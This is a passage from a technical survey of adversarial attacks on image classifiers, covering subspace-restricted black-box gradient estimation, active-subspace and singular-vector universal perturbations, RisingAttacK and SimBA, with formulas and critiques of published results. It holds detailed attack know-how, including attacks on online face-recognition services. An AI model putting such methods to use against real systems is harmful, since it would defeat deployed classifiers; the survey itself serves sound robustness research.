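Suppose the scores are exact and the loss is linear near $x$. The attacker measures the slope along $m$ random perpendicular directions of length 1, multiplies each direction by its slope and adds up the results. The sum is the projection of the gradient onto the span of those directions. *On the Convergence of Prior-Guided Zeroth-Order Optimization Algorithms* (Cheng, Wu and Zhu, 2021) proves that no other vector built from these measurements points closer to the true gradient.

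The cosine of the angle between the projection and the gradient is the alignment of that span. The span is a random $m$-dimensional subspace, so the square-root rule gives

$$E[\cos^2] = \frac{m}{d}$$

Now draw the $m$ directions from a $k$-dimensional subspace with alignment $a$. The subspace holds a share $a^2$ of the squared gradient, and the measurements capture an average share $m/k$ of that:

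$$E[\cos^2] = a^2\,\frac{m}{k} \qquad \text{for } m \le k$$

Restriction therefore multiplies the expected squared cosine by $a^2 d/k$, and it helps only if $a^2$ exceeds $k/d$. For a random subspace, $a^2$ averages exactly $k/d$, so there is no gain. Choosing $k$ random directions and then $m$ random ones within their span is just a roundabout way of choosing $m$ random directions. (*Subspace Attack* found accordingly that random subspaces did no better than the full space on CIFAR-10.)

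In the earlier ImageNet example, $d = 150{,}528$, $k = 1{,}505$ and $a^2 = 0.64$. With 150 directions, the typical cosine is about 0.03 in the full space and 0.25 in the subspace. An attacker in the full space would need about 9,600 directions to reach 0.25.

For smooth convex functions, Cheng and colleagues show that the guaranteed progress per step is proportional to the expected squared cosine. Doubling $m$ then halves the number of steps but doubles the queries per step, so the total number of queries does not depend on $m$. It depends on $d$ in the full space and on $k/a^2$ in the subspace. In the example, restricting the search to the subspace would cut the total 64-fold. Attack losses are not convex, so this is only a rough guide.

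The same gain applies when the attacker sees only labels. Ma, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Boosting Ray Search Procedure of Hard-label Attacks with Transfer-based Priors*, calculate that replacing each slope by its sign gives

$$E[\cos^2] = \frac{1}{d}\left(\frac{2}{\pi}(m-1) + 1\right)$$

which is about 64% of the score-based value when $m$ is large. A label-only attacker thus needs about 1.6 times as many directions, in a subspace as in the full space.

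Li, Xu and colleagues (2020) derived the corresponding formula for HopSkipJump restricted to a subspace in *QEBA*. In their example, each estimate uses 100 queries, and the subspace has a sixteenth of the dimensions and an alignment of 0.5. They state that the expected cosine rises from around 0.02 to around 0.06, but their formula gives only about 0.04, because it multiplies the cosine by $0.5 \times \sqrt{16} = 2$.

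Using a subspace does not improve gradient estimates in general. *Prior Convictions* argues that NES is already close to the best possible method for an attacker who knows nothing about the gradient in advance. The paper's formal bound on the gap between NES and the optimum is too loose to show this at realistic sizes, but random directions in such large spaces are nearly perpendicular, which makes NES almost the same as the optimal method. To do better, the attacker needs some prior knowledge of where the gradient points, which a well-aligned subspace can supply.

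### The ceiling

After $k$ perpendicular directions, the attacker has measured everything inside the subspace, so the cosine has reached $a$ and more queries cannot raise it. In the full space, the cosine keeps growing and overtakes the restricted estimate's at $m = a^2 d$. The table gives typical cosines for the ImageNet example.

| Directions measured | Full space | Subspace |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | 0.01 | 0.08 |
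| 150 | 0.03 | 0.25 |
| 1,505 | 0.10 | 0.80 |
| 15,050 | 0.32 | 0.80 |
| 96,338 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 150,528 | 1.00 | 0.80 |

Few attackers could make 96,000 queries for one step, so the crossover hardly matters here. It comes much earlier when the alignment is poor. At $a = 0.2$, searching the full space works better from about 6,000 directions upward.

The directions also have to be perpendicular for the estimate's cosine to reach $a$ after $k$ measurements. Independent random directions, as in NES, overlap increasingly as $m$ approaches $k$. With 1,505 random directions in the example, the cosine would be about 0.57 instead of 0.80. With 150, the overlap makes little difference.

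A small subspace may also contain no usable adversarial example, a problem Chen and colleagues ran into with ZOO. They optimised a 32 by 32 pattern with 3,072 dimensions and enlarged it to the size of the image. Within 1,500 rounds, this attack fooled an ImageNet model on 88.9% of 150 images, but it failed on a photograph of a bagel. They then tried to make the model label the bagel a grand piano, starting with 3,072 dimensions and widening the search to 12,288 and later 49,152. This attack succeeded after 15,227 rounds, or about 3.9 million queries, while a version without the gradual widening had not succeeded after 20,000 rounds. Both failures are what the theory would predict, though they involve only one image, which was chosen because it was hard.

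Another way around the ceiling is to add a promising direction to the random ones instead of ruling the others out. If the squared cosine between the added direction and the gradient is $D$, then with $m$ further random directions Cheng and colleagues obtain

$$E[\cos^2] = D + \frac{m}{d-1}(1 - D)$$

This is always at least $m/d$ and approaches 1 as the attacker measures more directions. A bad guess adds one query per step. A single direction with a cosine of 0.25 helps about as much as all 150 directions from the example subspace. Ma and colleagues extend the idea to label-only attacks.

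### Noise, curvature and repeated estimates

Because the derivation assumes exact measurements, it slightly understates how useful subspaces are. The typical slope along a random direction is 1/388 of the gradient's length in the full space and about 1/48 in the example subspace. If every measured slope has a random error of 1/388 of the gradient's length, the expected squared cosine falls by roughly half in the full space but by less than 2% in the subspace.

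Curvature also matters less when the slopes are steeper. Cheng and colleagues show that if the gradient changes by at most $L$ per unit of distance, a finite difference with step $\sigma$ is off by at most $L\sigma/2$. That error is smaller relative to a slope of 1/48 than to one of 1/388. A smaller $\sigma$ reduces the error further, but tiny steps are easily lost in rounding.

Rounding is a serious problem for HopSkipJump, which sets its step $\delta$ to the current distance from the original image divided by $d$. After 1,000 queries in the untargeted ImageNet test, the median distance was 9.75, so $\delta$ would be about 0.00006. Spread over all $d = 150{,}528$ values, this step changes each value by less than a millionth, but an 8-bit image can only change in steps of 1/255. To attack online face-recognition services, Li and colleagues therefore rounded each image before sending it and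 used the change that remained after rounding in their gradient estimate.

The derivation also assumes that the attacker carries no information from one step to the next, which is true of HopSkipJump but not of the bandit attack. *Prior Convictions* found that successive gradients along an NES attack typically had a cosine similarity of about 0.9, so an old estimate is still a good guide to the next gradient. With at most 10,000 queries and an L-infinity budget on ImageNet, NES failed on 22.2% of images. Carrying the estimate over reduced this to 11.6% without restricting the search to a subspace. Reusing estimates effectively makes $m$ larger than the number of queries per step, so the attacker reaches the ceiling of a subspace sooner.

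The failure rate fell further, to 4.6%, when Ilyas and colleagues also gave the same value to all the pixels in each 6 by 6 tile of the gradient estimate. Tiling reduces the dimension 36-fold, so by the formula it helps whenever the alignment exceeds 1/6. Against a different network, VGG16, with an L2 budget, the attack with both changes failed on 17.2% of images, compared with 11.6% for NES. Ilyas and colleagues had tuned the attack's settings on another network, so poor tuning, as well as poor alignment, may explain the higher failure rate.

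Li and colleagues' experiments roughly test the predicted saving. A subspace with a sixteenth of the dimensions and an alignment of 0.5 should reduce the number of queries by a factor of four. They ran HopSkipJump on 50 pairs of ImageNet images, in the full space and in three subspaces of that size, and counted how often the mean squared error fell below 0.0001. The full-space attack succeeded on 28% of pairs with 20,000 queries. The restricted attacks succeeded on 4% to 8% with 5,000 queries and 20% to 32% with 10,000, so the saving was closer to twofold. Part of the shortfall may come from the queries that HopSkipJump spends on binary searches and step sizes, which a subspace does not reduce. The alignment may also have been below 0.5 for much of the attack.

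### Are samples less sparse in a subspace?

Liu, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2019) give a more intuitive explanation in *A geometry-inspired decision-based attack*. Their label-only attack, qFool, uses random noise to find a boundary point near the original image, estimates the gradient there from label flips, then searches from the original image along the estimated direction. They argue that a fixed number of random vectors lie "more sparsely in the full space" than in a subspace, so vectors in a subspace are more likely to be spread symmetrically around the gradient. Their components in other directions then cancel better.

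Denser sampling is only part of the explanation. It gives a better estimate of the part of the gradient inside the subspace, with a squared cosine of $m/k$ instead of $m/d$. But the attacker wants the whole gradient, and missing the part outside the subspace multiplies the squared cosine by $a^2$. In a random subspace, the samples are as dense as in a well-chosen one of the same size, but the two effects cancel and the attacker gains nothing.

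Liu and colleagues tried low-frequency subspaces of different sizes on 250 images, and the best ones had between 70 × 70 and 90 × 90 dimensions, out of 224 × 224 or 299 × 299 (not counting colour). The sparsity argument doesn't explain this, because it implies that smaller is always better. The formula with alignment does predict a best size in the middle. If the lowest frequencies hold the most gradient per dimension, shrinking the subspace raises $a^2/k$ and improves the estimate, but only until $k$ is about as small as $m$. Below that, the ceiling $a$ limits the estimate, and it falls as the subspace shrinks. qFool typically used most of its 10,000 queries on its last gradient estimate, so $m$ was in the thousands, and so was the best $k$.

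The gain was modest. In a test with 50 images, restricting the attack to a 75 × 75 subspace reduced the median squared error at about 10,000 queries by a factor of 1.4 to 2.5 on three networks, which makes the perturbation 1.2 to 1.6 times shorter in L2. If the boundary is flat, the perturbation's length is inversely proportional to the cosine, so the cosine improved by the same 1.2 to 1.6 times, far less than the eightfold gain in the ImageNet example. With thousands of queries per estimate, the full-space attack already performed fairly well, and the restricted attack was probably close to its maximum.

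## Active subspaces and other directions computed from a model's own gradients

The most direct way to build a small subspace with high alignment is to compute gradients of the target model and keep the directions they share. This requires white-box access, and an attacker with that access could instead follow each image's own gradient in the full space. Shared directions are more useful for universal perturbations, where one pattern has to work on many images. For a single image, gradient directions can shrink an optimisation problem that is too large to solve directly.

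### Averaging gradients over data

Let $c(x)$ be a model's loss at input $x$. Multiply its gradient by its own transpose and average the result over the data:

$$C = E\big[\nabla c(x)\,\nabla c(x)^\top\big]$$

The eigenvectors $v_1, \dots, v_d$ of this matrix are perpendicular directions, sorted by their eigenvalues $\lambda_1 \ge \dots \ge \lambda_d \ge 0$. The active subspace is the span of the first $k$ eigenvectors. The idea comes from uncertainty quantification, the study of how uncertain inputs affect a simulation's output. *Active Subspace of Neural Networks* (Cui, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) applied it to image classifiers.

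Each eigenvalue is the average squared slope of the loss along its eigenvector. If all the eigenvalues after the first $k$ are zero, the loss never changes along the remaining directions. If they are small but nonzero, a function of $k$ variables can approximate the loss well.

Dohmatob and colleagues' theorem on viable subspaces uses almost the same matrix, but they first scale every gradient to length 1. Cui and colleagues don't scale the gradients, so images on which the loss is steeper count for more. The usual training loss for classifiers, cross-entropy, is almost flat where the model is confident and correct, so a few uncertain images can dominate $C$. A subspace that holds most of the total squared gradient may therefore still be badly aligned with the gradients of most images.

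For an ImageNet-sized input, $C$ has about 22.7 billion entries, but its eigenvectors can be estimated without forming the full matrix. If the columns of a matrix $G$ are the gradients at $m$ images, the left singular vectors of $G$ are the eigenvectors of the estimate of $C$ averaged over those images. Cui and colleagues save more memory by storing only a few columns and shrinking them each time a new gradient arrives.

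Active subspaces differ from the directions found by principal component analysis (PCA), which are those along which the data vary most. Cui and colleagues illustrate the difference with the function $f(x) = x_1 - x_2 - 1$ and points spread evenly over the unit square. The gradient is $(1, -1)$ everywhere, so the active direction is $(1, -1)/\sqrt{2}$, and a step of 0.3 along it changes $f$ by 0.42. The first principal component in their example is $(1, 1)/\sqrt{2}$. A step along it changes $x_1$ and $x_2$ equally, so $f$ stays the same.

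(They compute the principal component without subtracting the mean, so it simply points from the origin towards the centre of the square. With the mean subtracted, as is usual, the square varies equally in every direction and has no first component. The example still makes its point, which is that PCA takes no account of the function.)

### Cui and colleagues' universal attack

The attack looks for one perturbation $v$, of length at most $\delta$, that maximises the average squared change in the loss, $E[(c(x+v) - c(x))^2]$. For small $v$ this is approximately $v^\top C v$, and the best choice is the leading eigenvector scaled to length $\delta$, with either sign. Since the loss is not linear, Cui and colleagues take several steps and recompute the direction each time:

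1. Start with $v = 0$.
2. Add $v$ to every training image, and drop the images whose label has already changed.
3. Compute the leading eigenvector of $C$ at the remaining shifted images.
4. Try a step along it in both directions, scaling $v$ back to length $\delta$ if it has become too long. If neither direction raises the share of images fooled, shorten the step and try again.
5. Keep the better of the two and return to step 2. If even the shortest step brings no improvement, take it anyway and count a failure. Stop after more than ten failures.

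An attack must try both directions because squaring the change discards its sign. The squared objective can also favour a direction that raises the loss on some images and lowers it on others. Suppose half the images have gradient $(3, 1)$ and the other half have $(-3, 1)$. The average squared slope is 9 along the first axis and 1 along the second, so the leading eigenvector is $(1, 0)$. A step of length 1 in that direction raises the loss by 3 on one half and lowers it by 3 on the other. The average gradient is $(0, 1)$, and a step of length 1 along it raises the loss by 1 on every image.

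The better attack direction depends on how much the loss must rise before an image changes label. If it must rise by 2, the eigenvector changes the labels of half the images and the average gradient changes none. If a rise of 0.9 is enough, the average gradient changes all of them and the eigenvector still changes only half.

Cui and colleagues compared their attack with the standard universal method of Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues, which goes through the training images one at a time and adds whatever perturbation is needed to push each one over the decision boundary. They used Fashion-MNIST (small greyscale pictures of clothing), CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. The table shows the share of test images whose predicted label changed when the perturbation had an L2 norm of 10, averaged over ten runs with different training images. It also shows the computing time for the first two methods.

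| Dataset | Active subspace | Standard method | Random vector | Time, active subspace | Time, standard method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST | 73.3% | 49.1% | 12.3% | 1.4 s | 58.9 s |
| CIFAR-10 | 74.9% | 59.9% | 17.0% | 37.0 s | 181.7 s |
| CIFAR-100 | 83.5% | 77.4% | 52.0% | 14.3 s | 204.5 s |

The active-subspace attack did even better when all the images came from a single class, with 98.0%, 84.5% and 92.1% on the three datasets, presumably because gradients within one class have more in common.

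The perturbations also transferred well between five CIFAR-10 image classifiers: four ResNets of different depths and VGG-19, an older design. A vector computed on one ResNet changed 71% to 88% of labels on the other ResNets and 54% to 66% on VGG-19. The vector computed on VGG-19 changed 80% of labels on VGG-19 itself and 77% to 84% on the ResNets. It changed more labels on three of the four ResNets than on VGG-19.

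### How much of the gain comes from the subspace

The budget in these tests is large. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, an L2 norm of 10 amounts to a typical change of 0.18 per colour value on CIFAR and 0.36 per pixel on Fashion-MNIST, and anyone would notice either change. On CIFAR-100, a random vector of this length already changes more than half the labels, and the active-subspace attack leads the standard method by only 6 points. The transfer test has no random-vector results for the ResNets, so the high transfer rates are hard to judge.

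Cui and colleagues also stopped the standard method after ten passes because longer runs took too much time, although by default it has no limit. It was still 5 to 42 times slower than their attack, so the speed advantage looks real. The difference in success is less certain, because the standard method might have done as well with more passes.

More seriously, Cui and colleagues do not compare their method with a well-tuned gradient attack in the full space that increases the average loss over the same training images with the same budget. That attack would follow the average gradient instead of the leading eigenvector, and the example with two groups of images shows that neither is always better. Without this comparison, it is unclear how much of the benefit comes from the eigenvector and how much comes from taking many gradient steps and checking each one against the actual success rate.

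It is also doubtful that this attack searches a subspace. The leading eigenvector is the best direction in the full space for the squared objective, and the attack computes a new one at every round. The final perturbation is a sum of eigenvectors of different matrices, so it need not lie in any subspace chosen in advance. Each step does lie in the span of the training images' gradients, but so would a step along their average. Using only the first eigenvector would restrict the search to one dimension, but Cui and colleagues give no success rates at norm 10 for that version.

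Gradients also concentrate in fewer directions in some networks than in others. In separate experiments, Cui and colleagues used active subspaces to compress networks by replacing their later layers. In four hidden layers of VGG-19, each with 8,192 to 16,384 neurons, 36 to 105 directions were enough to capture about 95% of the gradient by their measure. The eigenvalues of ResNet-110 fell off more slowly, and compressing it to 50 directions reduced accuracy more. Cui and colleagues suggest that skip connections are responsible. A ResNet layer adds its input to its output, so its matrix of derivatives is the identity plus another matrix, and this sum is less likely to have low rank.

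This slower decay did not protect ResNet-110 from the universal attack, which changed 93% of its labels. Compression needs a few directions to carry nearly all of the gradient, but the attack can succeed without this because it needs only one direction that is steep enough on most images. The compression tests also measured gradients at hidden layers, while the attack uses gradients at the input.

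### Singular vectors of hidden layers

Two years earlier, Khrulkov and Oseledets (2017), in *Art of singular vectors and universal adversarial perturbations*, had built a similar attack that needs neither labels nor a loss. It tries to disturb a hidden layer as much as possible, on the assumption that the disturbance will grow on its way to the output. Let $J_i(x)$ be the Jacobian of layer $i$, the matrix of derivatives of the layer's outputs with respect to the input. The attack solves

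$$\max_{\|v\|_p = \varepsilon}\ \sum_{x} \|J_i(x)\,v\|_q^q$$

over a small batch of images. The solution is known as a $(p,q)$-singular vector. If $p$ and $q$ are both 2, it is the leading eigenvector of the sum of $J_i(x)^\top J_i(x)$. Replace the layer with the loss, which is a single number, and that sum becomes $C$ multiplied by the number of images. Cui and colleagues' first step is thus a special case of the singular-vector attack.

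For $p = \infty$, the algorithm is almost as simple as the fast gradient sign method. It starts with a random $v$. Each iteration multiplies $v$ by the Jacobian, raises the absolute value of each entry to the power $q - 1$ while keeping its sign, multiplies the result by the transposed Jacobian, and replaces each entry with its sign. When $v$ stops changing, the algorithm scales it to the allowed perturbation size. With one image and the loss as the layer, this gives exactly the fast gradient sign method's perturbation. Storing the Jacobians for a batch of 64 images would take about 30 terabytes, but automatic differentiation can compute both products without storing the Jacobians.

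Khrulkov and Oseledets computed perturbations from 64 ImageNet images, with an L-infinity limit of 10 on a pixel scale of 0 to 255, and tested them on the 50,000 ImageNet validation images. The best perturbation for each network changed the label of 60% of images on VGG-19, 52% on VGG-16 and 44% on ResNet-50. The VGG-19 perturbation changed more labels on the other two networks than their own perturbations did, with 60% on VGG-16 and 47% on ResNet-50. A perturbation computed from only 16 images changed 56% of labels on VGG-19.

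Perturbations that disturbed a layer more did not always fool the network more often. On VGG-19, the perturbation computed from the third layer of the third block disturbed that layer's output about four times as much as the best perturbation disturbed its own layer's, yet it fooled the network on only 52% of images. Perturbations from early layers tended to work best. Khrulkov and Oseledets note that these perturbations look like edges, which early layers detect, and suggest that edge-like noise spoils the low-level features many networks rely on.

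The attack's main advantage was that it needed few images. It reached roughly 60% with 32 images and about a minute of computation, while the standard universal method reached about 20% with 128 images and ten minutes. According to its original paper, the standard method needs around 3,000 images to reach 60%. Its need for more images may also explain some of Cui and colleagues' lead, since they trained both methods on at most 200 images.

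Kuvshinova, Tsymboi and Oseledets (2024), in *Sparse and Transferable Universal Singular Vectors Attack*, retested the original attack on nine newer ImageNet models, with 256 images and a budget of 10/255. They also ran the kind of baseline missing from Cui and colleagues' tests, a universal attack that uses stochastic gradient descent to increase the loss. The singular-vector attack beat this baseline on every model, for example by 50% to 17% on ResNet-101, 26% to 17% on a vision transformer and 13% to 8% on EfficientNet-B3. Kuvshinova and colleagues attribute the baseline's poor results to a lack of data, since it needs more training images than there are classes, and ImageNet has 1,000 classes.

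These results are fairly good evidence that singular vectors generalise better from a small batch of images. They provide little evidence about the effect of shrinking the search space, because both attacks could choose any perturbation within the budget and differed in what they maximised. The singular-vector attack's layer and value of $q$ were also tuned separately for each model.

Kuvshinova and colleagues' own attack restricts the search to 5% of the pixels. It runs the same iteration but keeps only the largest entries after each round, gradually reducing how many it keeps until it reaches 5%. It fooled ResNet-101 on 95% of images and the vision transformer on 53%, far more than the dense version. But it could change each selected pixel across the full range from 0 to 1, whereas the dense attack could change a pixel by at most 10/255. Moving 5% of the values by 1 gives a perturbation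 with 5.7 times the L2 norm of one that moves all of them by 10/255, so the sparse attack may have fooled more images simply because it was allowed larger perturbations.

### RisingAttacK

RisingAttacK, described in *Adversarial Perturbations Are Formed by Iteratively Learning Linear Combinations* (Paniagua, Savadikar and Wu, 2025), computes a new subspace for each image, whereas the universal attacks look for directions that many images share. It solves the ordered top-$K$ problem, in which the attacker chooses $K$ labels and tries to make the model rank them highest in a given order. For $K = 3$, the attacker might want the model to label a photograph of a cat as a car first, a tree second and a table third. This gives the attacker finer control over systems that use a whole ranked list, such as recommenders.

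The model ranks classes by their logits, the raw scores it converts to probabilities. An ordered top-$K$ attack on ImageNet must satisfy 999 inequalities between logits, because each target must score higher than the next and the last target must score higher than every non-target class. RisingAttacK reduces this to $6K$ inequalities, or 180 for $K = 30$, by tracking only the $K$ targets, the $5K$ highest-scoring other classes and a smooth maximum of the rest.

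At each iteration, the attack approximates the logits as linear functions of the image. The problem becomes a quadratic programme, which means minimising a squared length under linear constraints:

$$\min_\delta \|\delta\|_2^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad A\delta \le b$$

Each row of $A$ is the gradient of the difference between two logits, signed so that the inequality puts them in the right order. The vector $b$ contains the current gap between each pair. Paniagua and colleagues call $A$ the adversarial Jacobian. It has $6K$ rows and 150,528 columns, so solving for $\delta$ directly would be slow.

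A singular value decomposition $A = U\Sigma V^\top$ removes most of the unknowns. The right singular vectors (columns of $V$) with non-zero singular values span all the directions that affect $A\delta$. Any other component would lengthen the perturbation without helping to satisfy any of the inequalities, so the shortest solution has none, at least in the linear approximation and ignoring the limits on pixel values. The attack therefore only has to find the weights of at most $6K$ singular vectors.

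The published derivation then contains an error. The weights $\epsilon$ must satisfy $U\Sigma\epsilon \le b$, but the derivation multiplies both sides by $U^\top$ and solves $\Sigma\epsilon \le U^\top b$. Multiplying by a matrix with negative entries may not preserve an inequality. For example, two numbers can both be at most zero while their difference is positive. Leaving $U$ on the left would give a correct problem of the same small size. The printed algorithm is best read as a heuristic whose errors may be corrected in later iterations, since each iteration recomputes everything.

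After each solution, the attack trims the largest 0.5% of pixel changes, which are often extreme. While it has no recent success, it looks for the smallest change to the current image, which gets it to the required ranking quickly. Once it has succeeded, it looks for the smallest change to the original image instead, to shrink the perturbation.

Paniagua and colleagues tested RisingAttacK against four networks on 1,000 ImageNet images, with five target lists for each image. They compared it with *QuadAttacK* (Paniagua, Grainger and Wu, 2023), which solves a quadratic programme over the features that enter the network's last layer, then uses backpropagation to find an image that produces those features. The table gives success rates after 60 iterations, with QuadAttacK's rate listed before RisingAttacK's. ViT-B and DEiT-B are vision transformers.

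| K | ResNet-50 | DenseNet-121 | ViT-B | DEiT-B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% / 100% | 100% / 100% | 100% / 94% | 100% / 98% |
| 5 | 100% / 96% | 100% / 100% | 100% / 57% | 100% / 100% |
| 10 | 99% / 99% | 100% / 100% | 91% / 99% | 98% / 100% |
| 20 | 83% / 83% | 83% / 98% | 78% / 99% | 96% / 100% |
| 25 | 60% / 84% | 17% / 94% | 69% / 99% | 86% / 99% |
| 30 | 21% / 66% | 0% / 41% | 33% / 95% | 6% / 52% |

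RisingAttacK is clearly ahead for long lists. Where the two have similar success rates, its perturbations are also mostly between a quarter and a half as long in L2. (The paper's L1 and L2 headings appear to be swapped, as no vector has a larger L2 norm than L1 norm.)

Results for short lists are mixed, and RisingAttacK's 57% on ViT-B at $K = 5$ is odd. Each list of five targets is the start of the corresponding list of ten, so any image that achieves the ordered top 10 also achieves the ordered top 5. RisingAttacK succeeded on 99% of attempts at $K = 10$, so the lower figure at $K = 5$ must come from the algorithm or its settings.

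The claim that RisingAttacK "consistently surpasses" QuadAttacK is based on a combined score, the ratio of success rates multiplied by the average ratio of perturbation sizes. On ViT-B with $K = 5$, RisingAttacK scores better by 1.76 to 1 because its perturbations are smaller, even though its success rate is 43 percentage points lower. The average sizes also include only successful attacks.

The two attacks also need different amounts of computation for the same number of iterations. At $K = 30$ on ViT-B, RisingAttacK took 43 seconds per image and QuadAttacK took 5, so QuadAttacK could have run about eight times as many iterations in the same time. Its success rates for large $K$ rise steeply between 30 and 60 iterations. For $K = 1$, RisingAttacK was faster.

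RisingAttacK's advantage in success probably comes from minimising the change to the image directly, whereas a small change in QuadAttacK's features can require a large change in pixels. The singular vectors make the attack faster but don't explain this advantage, because an exact solver working on all 150,528 coordinates would find the same solution to each linearised problem.

Liu and colleagues show that the gradients used in ordinary white-box attacks also lie in a low-dimensional subspace. The gradient of any loss computed from the logits is a weighted sum of the logits' gradients, so it lies in a subspace with at most as many dimensions as there are classes. On ImageNet, that is at most 1,000 dimensions out of 150,528, even when the attack itself is unrestricted. But the subspace changes with the image, and an L-infinity attack that takes the sign of the gradient generally leaves it.

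### Gradient subspaces since 2019

Few attacks have used active subspaces since Cui and colleagues' paper. Most later work on neural networks has used them for other purposes. *Learning Active Subspaces for Effective and Scalable Uncertainty Quantification* (2023) applies them to a network's weights instead of its inputs, to estimate how uncertain its predictions are, and *Leveraging Active Subspaces to Capture Epistemic Model Uncertainty in Deep Generative Models* (2024) does the same for models that design molecules. *AGOP as Explanation* (2026) uses the average gradient outer product, computed from the score of the predicted class, to help explain which pixels a classifier relies on. It keeps only the matrix's diagonal, which takes up about 600 kilobytes for an ImageNet-sized input.

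*Optimization by Directional Attacks* (2025) comes closer, but it uses attacks to solve optimisation problems that contain a neural network. It notes that its attack step is less effective than it could be when the objective depends on only a few combinations of the network's outputs, and that the step could be adapted if those combinations were known.

Recent work on adversarial robustness more often studies singular vectors and other directions specific to one input. *Adversarial Training Without Input Gradients via Low-Rank Householder Expansions* computes seven such directions from the pattern of active units at the unmodified input, without differentiation. These directions become inaccurate once a perturbation is large enough to switch many units on or off.

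Keeping only the leading directions may also discard useful ones. *On Adversarial Vulnerability of Vision-Language Models* (2026) notes that most research on singular values and robustness has focused on the large ones. It also cites evidence that near-zero singular values in a network's weights suppress gradients, and that restoring those gradients makes attacks stronger. A subspace built from the largest observed gradients would miss any direction whose gradient had been suppressed this way.

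## Low-frequency and low-resolution subspaces

Image classifiers tend to respond strongly to smooth patterns, so attackers who cannot compute gradients can still guess roughly where the gradients point. This lets them choose a subspace of smooth perturbations in advance, without a reference model or any queries. They can build these perturbations by summing low-frequency waves or by enlarging a small pattern to the size of the image.

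### Slow waves and enlarged patterns

The discrete cosine transform, or DCT, describes each colour channel of an $N$ by $N$ image as a weighted sum of $N^2$ waves of the form

$$\cos\left[\frac{\pi}{N}\left(i_1+\tfrac{1}{2}\right)j_1\right]\cos\left[\frac{\pi}{N}\left(i_2+\tfrac{1}{2}\right)j_2\right]$$

Here $i_1$ and $i_2$ give a pixel's position, while $j_1$ and $j_2$ run from 0 to $N-1$ and set how fast the wave varies along each axis. The wave is constant along an axis when that axis's index $j$ is 0, and each increase of 1 adds half a cycle. The waves are orthogonal, so once they are scaled to length 1, a perturbation's wave weights have the same L2 norm as its pixel values.

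Keeping only the lowest eighth of the frequencies along each axis leaves 1/8 × 1/8 = 1/64 of the waves. In an image 224 pixels wide, the fastest remaining wave repeats about every 17 pixels. The attacker generates a random smooth perturbation by picking random weights for these waves, setting the other weights to zero and inverting the transform.

The spatial counterpart enlarges a small pattern of, say, 28 by 28 pixels eightfold in each direction. Copying each value into an 8 by 8 block is a form of tiling, as in the bandit attack, while bilinear interpolation blends neighbouring values. With three colour channels, either method gives a subspace of 2,352 dimensions, as many as keeping the lowest eighth of the cosine frequencies in each direction. The low-resolution and low-frequency subspaces differ slightly because the edges of the blocks contain some high frequencies, but most of their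 patterns are similar.

Guo and colleagues justify using low frequencies by analogy with JPEG compression, which uses the same transform. JPEG can discard much of the high-frequency signal because low frequencies contain most of the information that defines a photograph's content. A network that learns to recognise that content plausibly learns to respond to low frequencies.

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2021) provide some direct evidence for this in *Progressive-Scale Boundary Blackbox Attack via Projective Gradient Estimation*. They computed ten gradients of a CIFAR-10 network and found them concentrated in the low frequencies. But they had first enlarged the images from 32 by 32 to 224 by 224 pixels, so the network was trained on images without fine detail, which probably exaggerates the effect.

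Guo and colleagues also added random noise of a fixed length to 1,000 ImageNet images. The noise changed the predicted label most often when it contained only the lowest eighth of the frequencies along each axis, and least often when it contained all of them. In a linear model, random noise works best in the subspace with the most squared gradient per dimension. The peak at an eighth suggests that the very lowest frequencies have less squared gradient per dimension than slightly higher ones.

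### The boundary attack and NES at low frequencies

Guo and colleagues restricted two existing attacks by replacing their random noise with low-frequency noise. For one of them, the label-only Boundary Attack, the median number of queries needed to bring the mean squared error below 0.001 on a ResNet-50 fell from 4,020 to 1,128.

Not all of this saving comes from the subspace. The original attack spends two queries on each iteration, one after the random step and one after the move towards the original image. The low-frequency version uses a large fixed random step and needs only one. In iterations, the medians are about 2,010 and 1,128, a reduction of 1.8 times instead of 3.6. (The restriction may be what makes the larger step workable, in which case it deserves credit for some of the rest.)

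The low-frequency version also chooses a frequency range for each image. It runs several attacks in parallel, each using between 1/4 and 1/32 of the frequencies along each axis, and drops the worse half every 500 iterations. Four attacks would use 2,000 queries before the first cut, which is more than the reported median. Either the attack succeeds on most images before that cut, or the reported query count excludes the discarded runs.

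An error of 0.001 is also a loose target, equivalent to an L2 norm of 12.27. HopSkipJump searches the full space and still reached a median distance of 9.75 after 1,000 queries. The two tests were not matched, but better gradient estimation seems able to save as many queries as a smaller search space.

The other attack was NES, run as a targeted attack using the model's scores. Guo and colleagues kept half the frequencies along each axis, or a quarter of the dimensions, and the median number of queries fell from 22,389 to 12,444. The success rate within 100,000 queries rose from 94.7% to 98.6%. Even if the subspace had contained the whole gradient, the gain formula would allow at most a fourfold saving, so the observed 1.8-fold saving is reasonable. This attack also clips each pixel change to an L-infinity limit, which can reintroduce higher frequencies, so the perturbation is not strictly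 limited to low frequencies.

Low-frequency perturbations also work better against defences that clean up an image before classifying it. The ordinary Boundary Attack made no progress against JPEG compression or a reduction to 3 bits per colour value. The low-frequency version still brought the average error down to about 0.001 after 30,000 queries, without using any information about which defence was in place. These defences mostly remove fine detail, so they leave smooth perturbations largely intact.

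### SimBA in pixels and in cosines

SimBA, which Guo, Gardner and colleagues (2019), in *Simple Black-box Adversarial Attacks*, introduced, doesn't estimate a gradient at all. It needs the model's confidence scores and a set of perpendicular directions of length 1:

1. Pick a direction at random that the attack has not used yet.
2. Add a step of size $\epsilon$ along it. Keep the change if the model's confidence in the correct label falls.
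3. Otherwise, try the same step in the opposite direction, and keep that if it works.
4. If neither works, drop the direction. Repeat until the label changes.

Since the directions are perpendicular and the attack never reuses one, the perturbation after $T$ rounds has an L2 norm of at most $\epsilon\sqrt{T}$. Each round changes one colour value in the pixel version, or the weight of one wave in the cosine version. The cosine version starts with the lowest eighth of the frequencies and adds another 1/32 whenever it has used all the available ones.

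Both versions used a step of 0.2 against a ResNet-50 on 1,000 ImageNet images. The averages cover only successful attacks.

| | Median queries | Average queries | Average L2 norm | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untargeted, pixels | 944 | 1,665 | 3.98 | 98.6% |
| Untargeted, cosines | 582 | 1,283 | 3.06 | 97.8% |
| Targeted, pixels | 7,038 | 7,899 | 9.53 | 100% |
| Targeted, cosines | 4,854 | 8,824 | 7.04 | 96.5% |

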